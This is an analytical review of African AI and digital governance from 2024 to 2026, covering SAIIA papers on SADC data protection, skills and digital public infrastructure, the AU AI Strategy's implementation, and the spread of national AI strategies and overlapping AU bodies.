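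In that vision, everyone in SADC has meaningful internet access, shutdowns have ended, regulators have brought the collection of personal data under control, and member states have put the Data Policy Framework's recommendations into national law. Musoni and colleagues state that the workshop's narrative of a preferred future was "not a prediction or forecast", and its purpose was to help people agree on goals and work out what to do now. Its sentences about what SADC "commits" to do can be mistaken for official policy, but they record the hopes of workshop participants.

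The AU wants its digital single market by 2030, but even in these experts' preferred future, southern African states have until 2035 to put the data framework into practice. If both happened on time, the market could open as much as five years before the protections were complete.

The paper's recommendations are mainly for SADC and its members. They include a regional strategy on digital rights, a legal right to internet access, a common policy on data justice and a stronger place for human rights in SADC's development plan for 2030–2040. The paper also recommends that governments consult widely and assess the effects on human rights before starting digital projects, and that they run campaigns on digital skills and rights. The most practical proposals are to require a judge's approval before officials intercept communications, and to let countries that cannot afford new regulators give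 some of the work to existing ones. A proposed manifesto for responsible digital use seems much less likely to change anything. The paper does not cost its recommendations or rank them by priority.

The paper's advice on disinformation is riskier because it calls for governments to work with social media companies to stop the spread of disinformation, just after showing that some of the same governments use laws against false news to punish critics. Workshop participants wanted an agreed definition of false news that would protect free expression, but the paper does not offer one.

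### Three hopes for the AI Strategy

Musoni and colleagues raise four main concerns about AI in Africa. Companies and governments are using it without adequate data protection, and existing laws do not cover everything it does. Systems trained on biased data may discriminate against Africans or leave them out. Outsiders may extract African data and exploit the people it describes. African countries also lack the money to develop their own skills, research and infrastructure. Musoni and colleagues acknowledge the objection that early regulation could stifle innovation, and mention regulatory sandboxes, where developers test products under supervision, as a possible compromise.

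They also warn about deception. In 2023, criminals used AI to impersonate Moussa Faki, then chair of the AU Commission, and fooled several European diplomats. The authors urge SADC to act quickly because six of its members had elections in 2024. But by the time the paper appeared, South Africa, Comoros and the Democratic Republic of Congo had already voted.

SADC had no AI policy, so the authors looked to the AU. They expected its strategy to appear soon and hoped it would address bias and discrimination, give guidance on AI, particularly high-risk uses, and promote the rule of law. The Executive Council had adopted the strategy the month before, but the paper contains only hopes for it, not an assessment. Those hopes can be checked against the adopted text.

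The African Union came closest to meeting the first hope. It names bias and discrimination among the main risks of AI and calls for legal protection against them. It recommends assessing effects on women and minorities before and after a system comes into use, and paying outsiders to find biases. It also wants more AI in African languages. Its principle of non-discrimination lists sex, race, disability, religion and several other grounds, but not sexual orientation, which it leaves to a general reference to human rights law. The principle therefore does not explicitly mention the people Musoni and colleagues worried about most in a single market.

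The strategy does less to fulfil the second hope. The African Union recommends "risk-based regulations" but does not define which uses are high-risk or what rules should apply to them. A ministry would find no clear answer on whether it could use facial recognition in a public square. The AU proposes ethical guidelines for Africa and public registers of AI systems, which would record incidents and explain how to complain. These could become real guidance once written. The AU also warns against unlawful surveillance, but it lists policing and crime prevention among the public services that AI could improve and sets no limits there on police use.

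The meaning of promoting the rule of law "through AI" is unclear. If it means using AI in the courts, the African Union's strategy offers a little, such as a reference to transforming the justice sector. If it means keeping AI under the law, the strategy offers more. The African Union wants governance to rest on human rights and the rule of law, and wants member states to set up independent bodies that can oversee AI, enforce standards and give people redress.

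Much of this depends on the laws and regulators that the paper found missing. The African Union calls enacting and fully implementing existing kinds of law, including data protection law, a crucial first step in governing AI. Akana and King'ori also expect data protection law to be central, and point out that regulators in Senegal and Morocco have already acted against facial recognition. A country can do the same only if it has a regulator with the legal power to intervene.

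## Skills, institutions and the AI Strategy in practice, 2024–2026

Regulators and national strategies need trained people and working systems. Since the AU adopted the AI Strategy in July 2024, SAIIA has published a briefing on skills and a longer paper on shared digital systems. Both are about SADC, and neither names the AI Strategy.

### A skills briefing with three deadlines

*Skills Foresight in SADC* (Mwagiru, Cloete and Mzinyati, 2025), SAIIA's Policy Briefing 304, reports that enrolment in southern African education has improved, but graduation rates and results have not. Official curricula change slowly because approval takes a long time. Newer courses outside the formal system adapt faster, but their quality is harder to guarantee. The briefing calls for training that prepares people for work in renewable energy, digital services and AI.

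Their evidence is thin. They draw on two conferences and a workshop held between 2021 and 2023, and give no graduation rates or job vacancy figures for any SADC country. They propose three main measures, all "by 2026":

- The SADC Secretariat and member states would introduce a regional framework for skills foresight, which means working out what skills employers will need when the future is uncertain.
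- The Secretariat and UNESCO's regional office would set up a system for accrediting digital and green skills, including those learned outside formal education.
- SAIIA's own Futures Programme and the Centre for the Future of Work, at the University of Pretoria, would establish a framework for "anticipatory governance", so that SADC plans for changes in skills before they arrive.

Whether anyone met these deadlines has not been checked. They were demanding, because the briefing came out in March 2025, which left at most 21 months, and accreditation would require up to 16 governments to recognise the same certificates. Mwagiru and colleagues also say that nobody has assessed the region's skills system well enough, and recommend mapping it with help from the UN Development Programme. Oddly, they set no deadline for this mapping, though they set deadlines for the frameworks that ought to depend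 on it.

They refer to the AU only in passing. They mention Agenda 2063, its long-term development plan, cite the AU's 2021 report on African integration, and include its education strategy for 2016–2025 in a diagram. They use none of the three digital documents, although skills are a pillar of the Digital Transformation Strategy and an action area of the AI Strategy. The omission may not have mattered much, since *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026) found that the Digital Transformation Strategy gave limited practical guidance on teaching people about AI. Kenya has since put AI literacy into its own national strategy, where a school system would probably look first.

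### Shared systems for identity and payments

*Digital Public Infrastructure Futures* (Mzinyati and Cloete, Policy Insights 171, November 2025) examines the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which other services can run. More than 3.7 million people who have moved between SADC countries lack access to formal financial services, partly because national identity systems do not work together, and many of them rely on cash.

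SADC already has the payment part. Its system for settling large payments between banks dates from 2013, and a system for immediate payments followed in 2021. The committee of SADC central bank governors is now piloting the identity part with FinMark Trust and Co-Develop. If a Malawian applied for a bank account in Johannesburg, for example, the bank would query Malawi's identity system, which would confirm the person's identity in real time. Malawi would keep control of its citizens' data. Mzinyati and Cloete say this would avoid 16 separate bilateral agreements, though linking 16 countries in pairs would actually take 120.

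Mzinyati and Cloete borrow their main safeguard from India, where designers built rules into the software. In their version, the regional system would automatically reject any request for identity data without a time-stamped record of consent. This would stop some abuses, but software can confirm only that someone recorded consent, not that the person had a real choice, and a migrant who needs a bank account has little choice. It also would not stop a security agency from searching its own country's register. Mzinyati and Cloete also want justice ministries and civil society to share oversight with the central banks, which would help more.

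They consider fragmented law a greater threat than any technical weakness, and they want SADC members to ratify the AU's Malabo Convention and put it into national law within 18 months, or by about May 2027. That looks optimistic, given how slowly states have ratified it so far. Mozambique has ratified it but not yet passed its data protection bill, so putting the convention into national law may be harder than ratifying it.

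Their account of who has joined is unreliable. Relying on an article about digital inclusion, they name Comoros, Mozambique and Zambia as the only SADC signatories. Signing is a weaker step than ratifying, but the list omits Angola, Mauritius and Namibia, which have all ratified. The argument still holds, since 11 of the 16 members had not ratified.

Mzinyati and Cloete use AU documents more than the skills briefing does. They want SADC to harmonise its data laws on the basis of the Data Policy Framework and to adopt the African Digital Compact as its common position in international talks. The Executive Council adopted the Compact, a statement of African priorities for digital technology, alongside the AI Strategy. They mention the Digital Transformation Strategy only in a footnote.

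On data law, they complain that African governments emphasise safeguards, such as privacy, and neglect measures that help an economy use data. This change of emphasis is surprising, because they both co-wrote the 2024 paper that found southern Africans poorly protected. Both complaints can be true if governments write privacy laws and fail to enforce them, but then the remedy is enforcement, not fewer safeguards. They also count data localisation among the neglected measures, although it can obstruct the cross-border exchange they want.

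They call South Africa's G20 presidency an immediate opportunity for SADC, but their paper is dated the month the presidency ended. They also tell SADC to use a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which they say a summit in Kigali established in April 2025. They do not say how much anyone had paid in. The $60 billion is three-quarters of what Africa now invests in infrastructure each year, which *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*, from the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African think tank, estimates at $80 billion. A ministry would be unwise to plan around the fund before the money appears.

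### Ownership and the capacity to write rules

SAIIA's mid-2026 opinion article *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* mentions the AI Strategy in only one sentence, crediting it with emphasising Indigenous solutions. It then discusses the shortage of electricity. In May 2026 Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre that would have needed a third of the country's generating capacity. Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity, most of it better suited to running AI models than to training them. The article proposes that countries pool computing power, support small open-source models and bargain together for better access.

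The practical advice is sensible, but the article goes too far in concluding that only those who own the infrastructure gain the authority to write the rules. The European Union's influence over foreign technology firms, which SAIIA's 2022 paper acknowledged, rests on access to its market. A working digital single market might give Africa some of the same leverage, so this older AU goal may matter more for AI than the article suggests.

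South Africa's cabinet approved the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in March 2026, and it opened for public comment on 10 April. The minister withdrew it the same month, after at least six of its 67 academic references proved to be fabricated. According to SAIIA, the department had used generative AI to draft the policy and had not verified the results.

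The Villager, a Namibian news outlet, points out that the draft had passed every formal check on its way to Cabinet. That is worrying for the rest of the region, because South Africa has more universities and specialists than most of its neighbours, and a small ministry under pressure to produce a strategy would be at least as tempted to take the same shortcut.

SAIIA's other work on AI in this period adds little on the continental strategies. *AI, Employment and Economic Inclusion in Africa* (2026) describes a webinar held with the Gates Foundation on 25 May, at which a senior official from the South African department spoke. The organisers worried that unregulated foreign technology would displace workers in economies that already have high youth unemployment. They presented the draft policy as an example of the governance Africa needs, about a month after the minister withdrew it.

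### National strategies, money and staff

The AI Strategy depends on national governments, so the number of national AI strategies is a rough first measure of progress. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 states that have one. It is a case study based on a March 2026 workshop with officials from 12 countries.

| Year of adoption, according to the OECD | Countries |
|---|---|
| 2018–2023 | Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda, Tunisia, Ghana, Benin, Senegal, Zimbabwe |
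| 2024 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia |
| 2025 | Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Nigeria |

Comparing the OECD's 17 countries with the six that the AU counted in 2024 exaggerates the growth in national AI strategies. By the OECD's dates, eight countries had adopted a strategy before 2024, including three that the AU left out. Only between five and eight of the 17 adopted theirs after the AU adopted its AI Strategy, and some of those would probably have done so anyway. Four of the 17 are in SADC, namely Mauritius, Zimbabwe, Zambia and Lesotho, although the OECD also lists Lesotho among the countries still developing a strategy.

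Other counts are vaguer or lower, partly because there is no agreed definition of a national AI strategy. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) puts the number at twelve or more, but finds only three countries with fully developed policy frameworks. The OECD, for example, dates Ghana's strategy to 2023, while The Villager reports a formal launch in April 2026. More strategies are being prepared. Whitehead (2026), in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, reported in November that officials and development partners had reviewed Gabon's draft. On any of these counts, well over half of the AU's 55 members have no strategy.

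Countries with AI strategies may lack the money and staff to carry them out. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026), a study of financial technology in Nigeria, reports that national budgets set aside very little specifically for AI. Ghana is an exception, with a planned $250 million computing centre and a proposed national AI office. The OECD expects funding to remain limited because governments have other priorities and foreign aid is falling. It also says that AI projects often lack stable funding and technical staff once a pilot ends.

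The evidence on staffing is descriptive. Most countries have regulators with some relevant powers, such as data protection or telecoms authorities, but they have limited ability to assess the risks of AI. Skilled people also leave for jobs elsewhere. In most countries, responsibility for AI is spread across ministries that have only begun to coordinate. This evidence comes from governments well beyond southern Africa and supports what Mwagiru and colleagues say about skills and fragmented policy.

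There is less agreement about what to fix first. The ISS argues that Africa cannot gain sovereignty over AI without far more electricity and computing. It estimates that the continent needs $130–170 billion a year in infrastructure investment and now gets $80 billion. The OECD agrees that infrastructure is a constraint, but finds that useful AI in farming depends more on good local data, trusted advisers and affordable prices for farmers than on the most advanced models. The OECD's approach is the better place to start for a ministry with a small budget, because a soil map or a well-kept set of crop prices costs far less than a data centre and is useful whoever owns the model.

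### Too many bodies with similar names

The AU's own activity since 2024 has produced many institutions. Its Peace and Security Council created an AI advisory group in 2024, with one member from each of the AU's five regions and a mandate until 2028. In April 2026 the council acknowledged Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's champion for AI and digital health. The Kigali summit produced an Africa AI Council and a declaration endorsing an African scientific panel on AI. Almost every AU member signed the declaration.

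None of these is the Advisory Board or the Ethics Board that the AI Strategy proposed. Five bodies with overlapping names could all advise governments on AI. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has set up the Advisory Board, which the strategy scheduled for 2025–2026.

Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, trace the confusion to a working group that ministers requested in 2019, before the strategy existed. The group, chaired by Egypt, first met in February 2021 and set out to write a single African strategy, but little more emerged from it. In May 2022 it became known that an AU expert panel and the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, were overseeing a draft. Yilma and Wodajo could not tell whether this was the same project. In February 2025, seven months after the AU adopted the strategy, AUDA-NEPAD released its own AI roadmap as a "complementary resource". Governments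 looking for guidance therefore have two continental documents to read, and the roadmap offers only general recommendations on governance.

This is an example of the fragmented coordination that the Bennett School found in its study of AU documents, reported in Turobov's *Strategic paradox* (2025). Turobov's explanation is that the AU acknowledges its lack of electricity, money and skills but treats it as a reason to act, using ambitious policy to attract resources and build new institutions. This is a reasonable tactic for an organisation with few other tools, but Turobov warns that it can produce a vision that no institution is able to deliver. The study covers only what the AU wrote between 2017 and 2024, so it cannot show whether the tactic has worked.

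Regional blocs are now adding documents of their own. In July 2026 the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) began consultations on national AI strategies in its 21 member states, according to *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* (Whitehead, 2026). COMESA wants to harmonise its members' rules, yet it started with Kenya and Zambia, which already have strategies. By November, ministers of the East African Community had a draft regional strategy before them, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026). Kenya belongs to both blocs, so if they do not coordinate, it could have two regional texts to follow as well as the AU's.

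### Guidance, advocacy and time

Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the AU meant the AI Strategy to govern anything. Moussa Faki, then chair of the AU Commission, told ministers that the strategy and the African Digital Compact would serve as "advocacy instruments" in the negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact, which concluded in September 2024. That purpose explains why the AU finished the strategy so quickly in 2024, but it does not justify their further claim that the strategy was never meant to last. The AU would not have needed to include a timetable to 2030 if it had written the strategy only for those talks. When the Executive Council adopted the strategy, it first asked member states to support implementation.

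Gaining influence abroad is also a legitimate purpose for the strategy. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, treats it as a way for African states to agree on priorities before international negotiations reach their final stages. Those negotiations continue, and the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. But Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the strategy sets out a distinctly African position. It points governments towards foreign models, including a Canadian bill that was never enacted and a British one that the government never formally introduced.

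The better defence of a non-binding strategy is that AU members differ so much. A binding rule that Egypt could enforce might be impossible for a country with no data protection authority, and a rule that every member could meet might achieve little. Akana and King'ori therefore expected the strategy to be a "guiding light" for national rules, although they wrote before there was much evidence. *Priorities for Africa*, a brief from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, calls the strategy an important starting point, provided that countries make their own commitments and have strong institutions to back them.

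But guidance must be specific to help a weak institution, and on some points the AU has given none. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* notes that there is no continental standard for how regulators should test an AI system before a bank or lender uses it. A voluntary standard would cost the AU little and spare dozens of small regulators from each writing their own.

Critics also measure progress by new laws, which may be the wrong test. Yilma and Wodajo found in 2025 that only Morocco and Ethiopia had AI bills under way. allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), which Yilma wrote with Grace Mutung'u, adds Kenya to the countries with draft laws. The OECD argues that most countries do not need a comprehensive AI law yet, and would often do better to enforce the data protection and consumer laws they have. This argument is persuasive where regulators are short of staff,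 since a new law would add to their work.

Europe's experience is another reason for patience. The European Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018, but the EU did not adopt its AI Act until 2024. By that standard the AU, less than two and a half years after adopting its strategy, is not late. The comparison is generous to the AU, however, because the EU can pass laws that bind its members, while the AU would need another treaty like the Malabo Convention to bind its own.

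Lack of time is a good excuse for not yet having results that depend on power stations, new graduates or national budgets, but a poor one for not completing the tasks the AU set itself for 2025 and 2026, such as appointing an advisory board and writing a financing plan. Those tasks need a decision and a modest budget, and the first phase ends in December 2026.
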